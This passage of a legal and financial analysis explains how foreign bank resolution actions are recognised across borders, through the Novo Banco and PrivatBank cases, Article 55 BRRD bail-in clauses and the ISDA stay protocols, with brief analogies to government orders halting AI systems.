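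The Bank of Portugal changed its view in December. An internal memorandum suggested that Oak had been acting for Goldman Sachs and that Goldman Sachs held more than 2 percent of BES. On 22 December, a week before the first repayment was due, the Bank of Portugal decided that the loan "was not transferred to Novo Banco", with effect from 3 August. Goldman Sachs replied that it had only arranged the loan and did not hold 2 percent of the shares. The Bank of Portugal kept to its decision but acknowledged that a court would have to settle the point.

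This mattered because a lender to Novo Banco had a claim on a working bank, while a lender to BES had a claim on the remains of a failed one. Goldman Sachs and other investors, including New Zealand's public pension fund, had taken over Oak's rights. They sued Novo Banco in London in February 2015 for about $900 million, according to *English Court takes jurisdiction in $900 million claims against Portuguese rescue bank* (2015), a note from the barristers at Brick Court Chambers. The investors argued that the August decision had made Novo Banco the borrower and so bound it to the clause giving English courts jurisdiction. Novo Banco answered that it had never been a party to the contract.

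The High Court ruled for the lenders in August 2015. It relied on Article 66 of the 2014 directive, which requires member states to give effect to transfers. Portugal's August decision was a transfer, so England had to recognise it. The December decision declared that no transfer had taken place, so the judge considered it outside the article, and England would have ignored it.

The Court of Appeal reversed this in November 2016, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the reversal on 4 July 2018. Lord Sumption's judgment started from Article 3 of the 2001 directive instead of Article 66. Under Article 3, a measure must have the effects it has under the home state's law. Both sides accepted that, under Portuguese law, the December decision was conclusive unless a Portuguese court annulled it. An English court therefore had to treat the loan as never having been transferred, and it had no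 jurisdiction over Novo Banco.

According to its press summary (2018), the UK Supreme Court would not separate the two decisions because the directive is meant to deal with all of a bank's assets and debts in a single process under one law. If English courts recognised the transfer but not a later ruling on what it covered, Novo Banco would owe the money in London but not in Lisbon. The lenders also argued that the December decision was only provisional because they were challenging it in Portugal. The court rejected this argument because, under the 2014 directive, an appeal does not automatically suspend the measure. The judges considered the law clear enough not to refer any question to the Court of Justice.

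The English courts never decided whether Goldman Sachs held more than 2 percent of BES or whether Oak had acted on its behalf. Those questions belonged to the Portuguese administrative courts, where the lenders' challenge was still pending in 2018. JD Supra's *English law routes exhausted* noted that the loan might return to the English courts if the lenders won in Portugal. Automatic recognition can be hard on such creditors. The lenders had bargained for English law and English judges, but a foreign authority's decision, made four and a half months after the resolution weekend, deprived them of their solvent borrower.

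### Why the Austrian measures failed

Austria and Germany were bound by the same directives as Portugal and Britain, so a prior commitment between governments was not enough to secure recognition. It was still necessary, because before Iceland joined the EEA system, a French court would have had no duty under the directive to let Icelandic law cancel an attachment in France.

Unlike Heta, BES and Landsbanki were banks when their governments intervened. The measures against them also fitted the directive's definition once the higher courts had read it broadly. The High Court in London and the regional court in Munich both read their texts narrowly. The main difference is that the English ruling was appealed. A higher German court might have rejected most of the Munich judgment's grounds, but the question of Heta's status would have remained.

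Ramos and Solana offer another explanation, that both lower courts adopted narrow readings because they were worried about fairness to creditors. The facts give this some support, since Portugal had reversed its decision about one large loan just before a payment fell due, and Austria had cancelled debts selectively. But if fairness had decided the outcome, Goldman Sachs would have had a reasonable chance in the Supreme Court, which instead left the complaint to Portugal. Challenges in the home country can succeed, as they did when Austria's constitutional court struck down the 2014 law within two months of the Munich ruling.

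The directive can define its class of institution fairly easily because banks need a licence. An agreement to recognise AI halt orders would have to define its own class of companies or systems. If a government moved a failing developer's models into a new company, as Austria did with Hypo Alpe-Adria's assets, its orders might no longer take effect automatically abroad.

These cases were slow. The Landsbanki ruling came almost five years after the moratorium. The Oak lenders and Novo Banco spent more than three years disputing whether an English court could hear their case, and throughout that time Novo Banco, which Portugal had created to restore confidence, faced a claim of about $900 million. Automatic recognition lets an authority act without first asking a foreign court for permission. Creditors can still sue afterwards, but they are less likely to win.

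### After Brexit

The directive stopped applying between Britain and the EU at 11pm on 31 December 2020, when the Brexit transition period ended. If Portugal created another Novo Banco today, its decisions would not affect a loan governed by English law until the Bank of England recognised them under British statute. A British bail-in likewise has no automatic effect on debts governed by French or German law.

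Without recognition, the creditor's chances improve considerably. English judges have traditionally been reluctant to let foreign law change an English contract, and Ramos and Solana cite House of Lords decisions from the 1950s and 1960s involving the National Bank of Greece. The directive had displaced that tradition in the Oak case.

A recent German case shows the same problem in the other direction. In March 2024 the English High Court approved a company's restructuring plan, which extended the maturity of its senior debt and wiped out €245 million of lower-ranking debt for a nominal payment. German law governed the debt. A senior creditor that had not agreed to the extension sued in Frankfurt. According to the law firm Ashurst, the regional court there ruled in the creditor's favour on 22 August 2025 and refused to recognise the plan. The company was not a bank, and the 2001 directive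 would not have covered it even before Brexit. German courts would consider a Bank of England bail-in under different rules, and no reported case yet shows how they would treat one.

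## PrivatBank: the first use of Britain's recognition statute

Britain's recognition statute took effect in January 2015 and has also covered EU resolution actions since Brexit. By April 2026 the Bank of England had made one decision under it, according to the Bank's guidance page *International co-ordination*. That was in May 2021 and concerned PrivatBank, one of Ukraine's largest commercial banks. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) described the decision as perhaps the first of its kind in the world.

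### Ukraine's bail-in and the English loans

PrivatBank borrowed from international investors through UK SPV Credit Finance plc, a British special purpose vehicle (SPV), meaning a company that exists only to carry out a particular kind of transaction. The company sold notes, a form of bond, to investors and lent the proceeds to PrivatBank. It repaid the investors only with what PrivatBank paid it.

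English law governed four of these loans. *The PrivatBank (Recognition of Third-Country Resolution Action) Instrument 2021* (Bank of England, 2021) lists them as $200 million from 2010, $175 million from 2013, and two lower-ranking loans of $150 million and $70 million. They total $595 million, though PrivatBank had already repaid a little. *Bank of England recognizes Privatbank bail-in* (Concorde Capital, 2021) gives the amount outstanding on the notes as $555 million.

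In December 2016 the National Bank of Ukraine declared PrivatBank insolvent. Between 18 and 20 December, the Ukrainian authorities cancelled the four loans and gave UK SPV new shares in exchange. The state then bought all of PrivatBank's shares for a nominal sum, which left UK SPV with no money to pay its investors.

The authorities had selected debts that they believed PrivatBank owed to people connected with it, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's *Twist in the PrivatBank saga* (2025). They counted UK SPV as one of these creditors. Some of its notes apparently belonged to PrivatBank's former owners, Ihor Kolomoisky and Gennadiy Bogolyubov, or to their companies, but other investors had bought notes in good faith. PrivatBank later won an English judgment of nearly $3 billion against Kolomoisky and Bogolyubov, as Solicitors Journal's *Privatbank v Kolomoisky* reports.

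### The arbitration in London

The bail-in ended the debts under Ukrainian law, but the investors' trustee argued that it had no effect under English law. On 8 November 2017, the trustee began arbitration in London to recover the 2010 and 2013 loans. According to Mr Justice Zacaroli's judgment in *Madison Pacific Trust Ltd v Shakoor Capital Ltd & Anor* (2020), PrivatBank argued in its defence that the bail-in would cancel the loans once the Bank of England recognised it, and that illegal conduct by the former owners had made the loans unenforceable anyway.

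In June 2019 the arbitrators ruled on the illegality, deciding that PrivatBank owed nothing on notes held by the former owners but should pay the innocent investors, whom they considered victims of the fraud. But they had put off deciding the bail-in defence, so PrivatBank did not have to pay anyone yet. In March 2020 the High Court approved the arbitrators' plan for distributing the money. PrivatBank's *English court confirms payment scheme under awards issued by LCIA* stated that the bank would still pay nothing if the bail-in defence succeeded.

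The Bank of England recognised the bail-in at 10.23am on 14 May 2021. On 3 September the arbitrators dismissed all the claims, including those of the innocent investors. PrivatBank estimated that it had saved more than $1 billion on the four loans, including interest. In its view, recognition had cancelled the debts as of December 2016.

### Why recognition took more than four years

The Bank of England recognised the bail-in almost four years and five months after it took place. Cull writes that there was "no time pressure" because Ukraine made its request some time after the bail-in. According to a later High Court judgment, Senior Master Cook's *The Bank Of England v Treasury Solicitor* (2025), Ukraine applied in June 2017, six months after the bail-in. The Bank of England then took nearly four more years.

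The late request therefore accounts for only a small part of the delay. It may explain why the Bank of England saw no urgency, since the resolution weekend was long over and the state already owned PrivatBank. But investors were waiting for an answer from November 2017 onwards, and the arbitrators could not settle the bail-in defence without one. The Bank of England had also never made such a decision before, and Cull describes it as complex, requiring a thorough understanding of Ukraine's law and of what the Ukrainian authorities had done.

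The Financial Stability Board's Key Attributes call for an expedited process, but section 89H of the *Banking Act 2009*, which contains the British test for recognition, sets no deadline.

### The test in section 89H

The procedure starts when a foreign authority notifies the Bank of England of its action. The Bank of England must then decide whether to recognise all, part or none of it. The failing firm has to be one that would count as a bank, building society, credit union or investment firm if it were British, or the parent of such a firm. PrivatBank clearly qualified, but Heta, the Austrian company without a banking licence, might not have.

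The Bank of England next decides whether the action's objectives and expected results are broadly comparable to those of a British resolution. British objectives include keeping banking services running and protecting deposits and public funds. If the foreign action is not comparable, section 89H does not apply, and the foreign authority has to seek help from the British courts.

Ukraine had converted a failing bank's debts into shares, which the Bank of England can also do. Former bondholders are supposed to own the bank after a British bail-in, but UK SPV lost its new shares to the Ukrainian state almost at once. The Bank of England still considered the Ukrainian bail-in broadly comparable, but did not publish its reasoning.

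Once an action passes this test, the Bank of England may refuse to recognise it only if at least one of five conditions is met:

- Recognition would harm financial stability in the United Kingdom.
- The Bank of England needs to take its own action over the foreign bank's British branch to achieve the objectives of British resolution law.
- Creditors located or payable in Britain would, for that reason, be treated worse than creditors in the home country with similar legal rights.
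- Recognition would have material consequences for Britain's public finances.
- Recognition would be unlawful under the Human Rights Act.

Facts in the Bank of England's news release *PrivatBank Bail-in* (2021) make some of these easy to rule out. PrivatBank had no operations or banking customers in Britain, so there was no branch to take over and little risk to British financial stability. Investors bore the losses, and nothing suggests that the British government would have had to cover them.

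Creditor treatment was harder to judge, because UK SPV was a British company that had lost everything. But the Act prohibits treating creditors worse because of their location, and Ukraine seems to have chosen UK SPV for its suspected links to the bank's owners. The innocent investors' best argument was probably the Human Rights Act, which protects property, since they had lost their money through a measure aimed at other people.

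The Treasury must approve any decision to recognise a resolution action or to refuse recognition. John Glen, the minister responsible, approved recognition on 14 May. Five days later, Glen (2021) told Parliament in *PrivatBank (Recognition of Third-Country Resolution Action) Instrument 2021* that the Treasury and the Bank of England had "independently" found the bail-in comparable and seen no reason to refuse.

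After recognition, the foreign action has the same legal effect in Britain as if the British authorities had taken it. It overrides any contract or legislation that would otherwise prevent it. The Bank of England can also use its own resolution powers to support it.

Recognition does not mean that the Bank of England endorses the original action, and creditors can still challenge that action in its home country. Shakoor Capital, which had represented the innocent investors in the High Court, later sued in Kyiv to invalidate the agreement that turned UK SPV's loans into shares. As with Novo Banco, whether the authority had acted lawfully was left to the courts of its own country.

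### Decisions by officials and by courts

The British test comes from Articles 94 and 95 of the EU's 2014 directive on bank resolution, which cover actions taken outside the EU. The EU's grounds for refusal are nearly the same, except that the last is a conflict with national law, which is broader than Britain's ground of a breach of human rights. Ireland's version, reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation, also lets the Irish authority refuse to protect financial stability in another member state. Within the banking union, which includes the eurozone countries, the EU's Single Resolution Board assesses the foreign action and makes a recommendation to the national authorities. Switzerland also leaves recognition to officials.

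In the United States and Japan, courts decide on recognition, building on insolvency procedures. Guo (2020), in *Recognition of foreign bank resolution actions*, considers the American procedure, Chapter 15 of the Bankruptcy Code, inadequate for banks. It excludes any foreign bank that has a branch or agency in the United States, as most large international banks do. If the German bank in the earlier example had a New York branch, the German authority could not use Chapter 15 to enforce its cut to the New York fund's debt. Even for a bank without a branch, recognition automatically brings only limited protection for its American assets, and what else a judge would grant is uncertain.

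Officials can act faster than a court because they can begin before the bank fails. A court normally has to wait for an application, and creditors who stand to lose money will want to be heard. The Bank of England may already know the bank from its crisis management group. It can study a planned bail-in confidentially and announce recognition the moment the home authority acts, as it prepared to do in March 2023. Its guidance, published after the PrivatBank case, asks foreign authorities to make contact before they act. They should expect questions about how creditors rank in the home country, who will bear losses and in what order, and how British creditors will fare.

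A court, by contrast, has no stake in the outcome and usually explains its decision. Baker (2022), in *Bank of England first bail in recognition*, criticises the Bank of England for not publishing its reasons in the PrivatBank case. The decision overrode property rights, and creditors of other banks cannot learn from it how the Bank of England will apply the test next time. Baker adds that it is unclear how much weight the Bank of England gave to the Ukrainian litigation over the bail-in's legality. Guo answers that a pending challenge at home should not block recognition, because resolution serves the public interest and creditors can still seek a remedy there.

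A recognition decision cannot be appealed. Creditors could have asked for judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official decision was lawful, but PrivatBank announced in August 2021 that nobody had done so in time, so no English court has reviewed the only decision made under section 89H.

One investor, Concorde, tried to find out more through the case in Kyiv. The Ukrainian court asked for a copy of the National Bank of Ukraine's request for recognition, and in January 2025 the High Court in London ordered the Bank of England to provide it. Cook cancelled the order six weeks later because the document was confidential by statute and neither the National Bank of Ukraine nor PrivatBank had agreed to its release. Cook also accepted that disclosure could make it harder for the Bank of England to communicate confidentially with other central banks.

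That concern is reasonable, but it also shows why the Bank of England is less independent than a judge would be. The Bank works with foreign authorities regularly and may one day need them to recognise a British bail-in. Officials are still the better choice for a decision that has to be ready by Monday morning. They could publish their reasons afterwards without delaying the decision, and in this case the Bank had nearly four years to do so.

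### The host country's veto

The five grounds give Britain a veto when its own stability, creditors or budget are at stake. Guo defends this kind of veto because a home authority has no binding international duty to protect anyone outside its own country. The threat of refusal would give an American authority a reason not to save money by imposing heavier losses on British depositors than on American ones. A parliament is also more likely to pass a recognition statute if the statute keeps some protection for its own citizens.

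The drawback is that the veto is most likely to matter when recognition is most needed. Suppose a large American bank fails and its bail-in would cause heavy losses at British pension funds. The Treasury could plausibly argue that recognition would harm British financial stability, and it would also help judge that argument. Investors could not be sure beforehand what Britain would decide. If it refused, the bail-in might fail, and the bank's collapse could do more damage in London than the pension funds' losses would have done.

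Guo proposes keeping the veto but reading it narrowly. A host should refuse on grounds of financial stability only in severe and exceptional cases, and on fiscal grounds only if recognition would require massive public spending. Discrimination against foreign creditors should always justify refusal, because an authority can spread losses evenly without giving up its objectives.

A short list of grounds for refusal at least makes rulings easier to predict than the alternatives do. Chinese law allows a court to refuse recognition to protect sovereignty, security, the public interest or Chinese creditors, and requires the other country to have recognised a Chinese judgment first. Removing the veto does not guarantee recognition, since the Munich court rejected Austria's measures even though the applicable directive gave it no general right to refuse.

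PrivatBank did not seriously test the British veto, because little in Britain depended on the outcome. The five grounds do not mention relations with the other government. In December 2022 British ministers used sanctions regulations on Russia to create an exception to the Bank of England's duty to decide on requests, but they did not change the five grounds.

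## Article 55: the European Union's bail-in recognition clause

Article 55 of the European Union's 2014 Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive (BRRD) requires EU banks to obtain their creditors' advance written agreement to a bail-in. A bank with this agreement is less dependent on a host authority recognising the bail-in afterwards. The requirement has applied across the EU since 1 January 2016, and some member states started earlier.

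The Council of the European Union's *Article 55 BRRD 'Contractual recognition of bail-in'* (2017), a working paper for government negotiators, reproduces the article's original wording. When a bank takes on a debt under the law of a non-EU country, the contract must contain a bail-in term, in which the creditor recognises that a resolution authority may write down or convert the debt and agrees to be bound if that happens. Contracts under a member state's law do not need the term, because recognition inside the EU is automatic. Article 55 also leaves out debts exempt from bail-in, deposits by individuals and small businesses, and debts that a bank took on before the rule applied.

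The resolution authority can ask the bank for a legal opinion on whether the recognition clause is enforceable. If the bank leaves the clause out, the authority can still write down the debt under its own law, but a foreign court may not recognize the write-down.

### The parts of a standard clause

In 2015 a group of law firms wrote a model clause for two trade bodies, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) and the International Capital Market Association (ICMA). ICMA's *Article 55 of the BRRD and post-Brexit transition period* (2020) reprints it with notes that match each part to the EU rule it is based on. This version is for contracts such as the agreements under which banks help companies sell bonds. AFME has separate wording for a bank's own bonds, but an EU regulation lists the elements every such clause must contain.

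The model clause opens with the words "notwithstanding and to the exclusion of any other term", which give it priority over anything else the parties have agreed, in this contract or elsewhere. Without these words, a creditor could cite another term that forbids reducing the debt without the creditor's consent, and a judge would have to decide which term prevailed.

The creditor next acknowledges that the authority may use its bail-in powers on the debt, which makes it hard to argue later that the cut came as a surprise. Because a creditor can know about a risk without consenting to it, the clause also has the creditor agree to be bound by the result. The authority may reduce or cancel the debt, convert it into shares of the bank or of another company, change the interest or the repayment date, or suspend payments for a time.

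The creditor also accepts any change to the contract's terms that the authority considers necessary to carry out the bail-in. If the authority halves a bond's principal, for instance, the old schedule of interest payments no longer matches the amount owed, and the creditor cannot insist on it.

The powers appear in a separate schedule of national bail-in laws, which the Loan Market Association, another trade body, publishes and updates. A creditor who signed in 2016 has therefore agreed to the powers as later legislation defines them. The parties do not have to rewrite the contract whenever a parliament amends its banking law, but the creditor must accept rules before they are written.

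ICMA's notes warn that English law allows a party to assign the benefit of a contract but not the burden, so someone who buys the debt might claim the money without having accepted the bail-in. The notes advise lawyers to make any assignment depend on the bank's consent, which the bank should give only if the buyer accepts the clause too.

### A bond cut by 60 percent

Suppose the German bank in the earlier example has issued $1 billion of bonds that all rank equally, and the New York fund holds $100 million of them under New York law. The bank fails, and the German authority needs $600 million to rebuild the bank's capital. It converts 60 percent of every bond into new shares, so the fund now holds $40 million in bonds, plus shares in place of the other $60 million. The fund sues in New York for the full $100 million.

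If the bond contains the clause, the bank can show the judge that the fund agreed to accept a reduction by the German authority. The authority made one, so the bank owes $40 million on the original schedule. Without the clause, the judge has to decide whether a German order can change a New York debt. If the judge decides it can't, the bank owes $100 million and its new capital is $60 million short.

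The authority could have avoided the shortfall by leaving the fund's bond out of the bail-in and taking the whole $600 million from the other $900 million of bonds. Holders of those bonds would then have lost 66.7 percent instead of 60 percent. But the authority would have had to decide this during the resolution weekend, long before any judge ruled.

The clause turns a question of foreign public law into one of contract. The German order triggers a term of the contract, much as a central bank's announcement changes the payments on a loan whose interest follows the official rate. A judge can enforce that loan without accepting that the central bank has any authority over the borrower.

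The clause does not remove every question of public law. The fund agreed to the use of bail-in powers under German law, so it could argue that the authority had exceeded those powers. The Munich court made a similar finding about Heta, ruling that Austria had exceeded the directive's scope. A New York court might also refuse to enforce a term that offended local public policy. US securities law remains a separate obstacle.

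### Why counterparties refused

The Financial Stability Board had proposed recognition clauses for debt instruments, such as bonds. Article 55 went much further and covered nearly every liability that an authority could in theory bail in. In June 2015, six months before the deadline, AFME's *Contractual recognition of bail-in* set out the industry's objections. AFME supported the aim but thought banks could not persuade many counterparties to sign.

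Trade finance was one of the hardest cases for Article 55. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay an exporter who shows that the goods have shipped. Suppose a French importer buys coffee from a Brazilian company, and the importer's bank issues a letter of credit under Brazilian law. The exporter is not the bank's customer and may never have negotiated with it. Under Article 55, the exporter had to accept that a French authority might reduce what the bank owed it. A bank from outside the EU could offer the same letter without that condition.

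Indemnities, which are promises to cover somebody's loss if it occurs, raised a different problem. Banks routinely give them in many kinds of contracts, and each one under foreign law needed the clause, even though most indemnities never lead to a payment.

Clearing houses and payment systems outside the EU write one set of rules for all their members, and AFME thought it highly unlikely that they would change those rules for European banks. EU law exempted debts to the EU's own designated systems from bail-in, but not debts to foreign ones. AFME considered this contrary to the Key Attributes' rule against discriminating between creditors by nationality. The duty to include a recognition clause applied even to hotel bookings, car rentals and currency trades that dealers agreed by word of mouth.

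A sample of six banks included 230 branches of EU institutions in 47 jurisdictions outside the EU. This shows how many legal systems the rule affected, but AFME did not report how many counterparties had refused. Its members also had a commercial interest in less paperwork and in competing on equal terms with American and Asian banks.

AFME's best argument was that authorities would probably never bail in most of these liabilities. An authority that wants a bank to keep making payments has no reason to cut what the bank owes to a clearing house. AFME therefore proposed limiting the duty to bonds and other debt instruments, all other debt that counts towards a bank's required loss-absorbing resources, and anything else the authority thought necessary. It also complained that nobody had properly studied the effects of Article 55, although the European Commission had recorded "major concerns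 over the practicality of this measure" in 2012.

### The exception for impracticable cases

By January 2017, EU governments were discussing a Commission proposal that would let authorities waive the duty to include the clause. The draft allowed a waiver only if foreign law already gave effect to the bail-in and including the clause was also impracticable. Several governments pointed out that the two conditions could not both be met. They also disagreed about what "impracticable" meant. One wanted to replace it with "impossible", and another suggested capping waivers at a small percentage of a bank's balance sheet.

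The directive that followed in 2019 let the bank decide first whether including the clause was legally or otherwise impracticable. If the bank decided it was, it had to notify its resolution authority, which could disagree and require the clause. The preamble gave examples of impracticable cases, including a liability that would arise only from a breach of the contract.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical standards under EU banking law, took a stricter view in its consultation on the details. It left a counterparty's refusal off its list of grounds, although refusals were a large part of banks' complaints. A bank whose counterparty would not sign therefore needed another ground or had to give up the business. The EBA also proposed that liability for breach of contract should not qualify.

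The second proposal drew an objection from the syndicated loan market, in which several banks lend jointly to one borrower. *Response to eBA consults on technical standards on impracticability of contractual recognition* argues that the clause would achieve nothing in these contracts. The lending banks owe duties such as passing on payments and keeping information confidential. If a bank breaches one of these duties, nobody knows how much it owes until a court awards damages, and the debt then arises from the judgment, which contains no bail-in clause.

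The argument is persuasive if the judgment comes before the bail-in, but if the bail-in comes first, the court could apply the clause when it calculates what the bank owes. The response also noted that British regulators already allowed banks to leave the clause out in such cases, which could make EU banks less attractive lenders.

The SRB, the Single Resolution Board responsible for the eurozone's largest banks, simplified the notification procedure for four kinds of contract:

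- trade finance under international frameworks
- project finance on official standard terms
- services from payment and clearing systems whose terms members cannot negotiate
- minor operating contracts in which the supplier sets the terms

Three of the four had featured in AFME's complaint. Project finance was the addition.

The exception is never available for some debts, which the law firm Clifford Chance lists as Additional Tier 1 instruments, Tier 2 instruments, and unsecured bonds and other instruments that create or acknowledge a debt. Additional Tier 1 and Tier 2 instruments are debts that count as part of a bank's capital because they take losses before ordinary debt. An authority relies on all of these debts in a bail-in, so a missing clause would do the most damage in their contracts.

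The clause is also easiest to include in these debts, because a bank writes the terms of its own bonds and investors who dislike them can buy something else. The bank has its own reason to comply, because a foreign-law debt without the required clause does not count towards its minimum requirement for own funds and eligible liabilities (MREL), the capital and loss-absorbing debt that EU law makes it hold. A bank that omitted the clause from a $100 million bond might have to issue another $100 million to replace it.

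### The 2026 amendment

Legislators conceded in the preamble to the European Union's *Direttiva UE 2026 806* (2026), published on 20 April, that the duty and its notification procedure were still needlessly broad, complex and burdensome. The directive exempts banks that the authorities plan to put into ordinary insolvency and subsidiaries for which the resolution plan does not provide separate resolution action. An authority can reimpose the duty on either. If a company uses the exemption, its foreign-law debts without the clause do not count towards MREL.

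Banks that remain under the duty will no longer have to notify the authority each time they use the impracticability exception, but only if debts without the clause exceed 10 percent of a class of liabilities that includes debt eligible for MREL. For example, if such a class totals €2 billion and including the clause is impracticable for €150 million of it (7.5 percent), the bank need not notify the authority. At €250 million (12.5 percent), it must notify the authority and give its reasons. The authority can require the clause if it disagrees, and can order the bank to change how it uses the exception.

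The threshold deals with a danger of a narrower rule, which is that small omissions add up. If a fifth of a class escapes a bail-in, the other creditors in that class must absorb its share. Some of them might then lose more than they would have in an ordinary insolvency, which would entitle them to compensation.

The amendment also exempts wholly contingent liabilities, which arise only if some uncertain event occurs. An indemnity against lawsuits that nobody has brought, for example, will no longer need the clause. But if a bank has already caused a loss and only the amount or timing of the payment is uncertain, the liability will still need the clause. An authority could cut such a liability by 60 percent now, and the cut would take effect once the amount was settled. If a court later fixed the compensation at $5 million, the bank would pay $2 million.

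Clifford Chance expects the change to have only a limited effect because so many liabilities of this second kind remain. The change may also increase other creditors' losses. Clifford Chance's *New EU rules on bank crisis management and deposit insurance (Part 1)* (2026) explains that an authority that cannot bail in a contingent liability must still raise enough capital to cover the loss that liability might cause, largely from bondholders and others whose debts it can cut.

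Member states must apply the new rules from 12 May 2028, almost thirteen years after AFME's complaint. By then the EU will have moved much closer to AFME's proposal, though the duty will still cover some liabilities that are not debt instruments. The wide scope probably added little to what an authority could collect in a bail-in, because the bonds that matter most were always the easiest contracts to change. Most of the argument since 2015 has been about contracts where the other party sets the terms or has no reason to accept the clause.

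Governments would face a similar choice if they required cloud contracts to include a term accepting foreign AI halt orders. Most cloud customers run websites or office software, and a rule that covered all of them would create thousands of negotiations over computing that no government is likely to halt. A rule covering only the largest AI training contracts would involve far fewer parties, but customers might split their work into smaller contracts to stay below the limit. One answer, following the EU's 10 percent test, is to measure the total across contracts as well as the size of each.

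### Court decisions and English law

No court appears to have ruled on whether an Article 55 clause binds a creditor who sues outside the EU, partly because EU authorities have rarely carried out resolutions. By 2025, member states had mostly dealt with failing smaller banks under their own national rules, according to the preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the text that governments agreed before the 2026 amendment. Many of these smaller banks depend on deposits and have few bonds to bail in.

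Confidence in the clause therefore rests on legal opinions and on the general willingness of commercial courts to enforce contracts. That is a reasonable basis, especially for bonds sold to professional investors, but ICMA still tells lawyers to consider taking advice on whether the clause works under the contract's governing law.

Brexit greatly increased the number of contracts that need the clause. EU banks could borrow under English law without it until 1 January 2021, when English law began to count as foreign law under Article 55. They then had to add the clause to new English-law contracts and to older ones they materially amended. Britain kept its own version of the rule, so British banks needed a British clause in contracts under French or German law.

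| Bank that owes the debt | New York law | English law | French law |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bank | EU clause | EU clause | No clause |
| British bank | British clause | No clause | British clause |

If an EU bank and a British bank both take on obligations in the same New York law contract, the contract needs both the EU and UK clauses or a combined one.

ICMA expected little practical change, because the clauses only acknowledge powers that the authorities already had before Brexit. That is fair for new contracts, but if the German authority today cut an English-law bond that a German bank issued in 2018 without a clause, the cut would depend on recognition by the Bank of England.

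## The ISDA resolution stay protocols

Derivatives dealers adopt stays through protocols, which are standard texts published by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA). Each bank signs one standard letter, which amends its contracts with every other bank that has signed. This is faster than the process under Article 55, where a bank has to add the bail-in clause to its contracts one by one. ISDA's first resolution stay protocol took effect on 1 January 2015, a year before Article 55 applied across the EU.

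### One letter for many contracts

ISDA is a trade body for the derivatives market. According to ISDA (2014), it had over 800 members from 64 countries, including banks, insurers, investment managers and energy companies. It writes the ISDA Master Agreement, a standard contract for derivatives that two firms trade directly with each other. The firms sign it once, and their later trades become part of it. If one firm fails, the other can end all their trades and net them. For example, if a failed bank owes a fund €10 million on one swap and the fund owes the bank €7 million on another, the fund has a claim for €3 million.

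The Master Agreement also lists the events that allow a party to terminate. These include the insolvency of the other party or of a company that has guaranteed that party's obligations, and the parties can name other affiliates whose failure also counts. The terms about guarantors and affiliates create cross-default rights.

Eighteen banks that all trade with one another form 153 pairs (18 × 17 ÷ 2), so amending their contracts pair by pair would take at least 153 negotiations. With a protocol, each bank sends ISDA an adherence letter whose wording it cannot change. Once ISDA has accepted letters from two parties, the protocol's terms become part of every covered contract between them. In practice there are more than 18 letters, because a subsidiary that has signed its own Master Agreement must also adhere. Each letter costs $1,000, according to ISDA's guide to the 2015 protocol, and ISDA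 publishes the names of all signatories.

A protocol changes only the agreements that exist when the later of the two parties adheres to it. It covers new trades under an existing Master Agreement, but a new Master Agreement must include a sentence incorporating the protocol. In ISDA's example, two firms that adhered on 12 November 2015 and signed a new agreement on 1 December would have had to add that sentence.

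Leaving a protocol is difficult. Each October, a signatory can give notice that it will not amend its contracts with firms that join after the end of the year, but the amendments it has already made remain in force. A bank therefore cannot withdraw on its own when a trading partner starts to look weak.

### Accepting another country's stay

Under Section 1 of the 2015 protocol, each party agrees that if the other party, or certain companies related to it, enters resolution, its own termination rights will be no greater than if the law of the resolution authority's country governed the contract. The same rule applies to transfers, so if the authority moves a swap to a bridge bank, a contract term forbidding transfers will not stop it.

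ISDA illustrates this with a British bank holding company whose American subsidiary has trades with an American counterparty under New York law. When the parent enters resolution, British law bars the counterparty from using its cross-default right, but a New York court might not apply British law. If the companies have signed the protocol, the counterparty has already agreed to the British stay as a term of its contract.

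The regimes of France, Germany, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States qualified by name. Other members of the Financial Stability Board could qualify later, and the 2015 version added any country where a G-SIB has its headquarters. Because signatories were agreeing to some laws that did not yet exist, the protocol set minimum safeguards. A regime that qualified later had to protect netting and limit any stay to two business days, the length that the Key Attributes give as an example.

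A later regime must meet the safeguards when it first qualifies and again when an authority uses it. If a country's law allowed a stay of two days but its authority suspended termination rights for a week, the protocol would not oblige foreign counterparties to wait.

ISDA has added annexes that explain how the protocol applies to particular countries. A table from ISDA (2020) lists annexes for Spain, Italy and the Netherlands in 2016, Sweden and Hong Kong in 2017, and Canada in March 2020. A firm that signs one annex must sign all those published so far.

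The protocol also protects signatories against changes in the law. If a country amends its regime in a way that weakens certain creditors' termination rights, a signatory can opt out of future resolutions under that regime. The standard Article 55 clause does not give creditors this option, which makes the protocol easier to sign but less dependable for authorities. Firms send opt-out notices directly to each other and ISDA keeps no database of them, so its public list of signatories does not show whether an opt-out applies between any two of them.

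### A stay for ordinary US bankruptcy

Section 1 of the protocol does not help when an American parent company files for ordinary bankruptcy, because the US Bankruptcy Code contains no stay on cross-default rights for a counterparty to accept. Section 2 creates such a stay by contract. This supports a strategy called single point of entry, in which only the parent company at the top of a group enters proceedings while its subsidiaries keep operating.

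Suppose a Japanese bank has a swap with a solvent subsidiary of an American group, and another company in the group files for bankruptcy. If that company did not guarantee the swap, Section 2 removes any right the Japanese bank had to terminate the swap because of the filing. The bank loses little, since its counterparty is still solvent.

If the bankrupt company did guarantee the swap, as Lehman's parent had done for most of its group's derivatives, the Japanese bank has more to lose. Under Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganising a company, the bank must wait for one business day or 48 hours, whichever is longer. If the company files at 8pm on a Friday, the 48 hours end on Sunday evening, so the business-day rule applies and the stay continues into Monday. If it files at 9am on a Wednesday, the 48-hour rule applies and the stay ends at 9am on Friday.

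The stay can then become permanent, provided the Japanese bank still has a guarantee. The guarantee can be transferred to a newly formed bridge company or a third party, or it can remain with the bankrupt parent if claims under it get priority in the Chapter 11 case. In both cases, the subsidiary must keep making every payment and delivery due under the contract. If these conditions are not met, the Japanese bank can terminate the contract once the stay ends.

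The Japanese bank always keeps its right under Section 2 to terminate if the subsidiary itself fails to pay, fails to deliver collateral or enters insolvency. The protection for guaranteed trades does not apply if the guarantor goes into Chapter 7, the American procedure for liquidating a company.

The 2014 protocol worked in nearly the same way as the 2015 version, which replaced it for firms that signed both. In both, Section 2 could not take effect until US regulators issued rules requiring it.

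### An English-law swap over a resolution weekend

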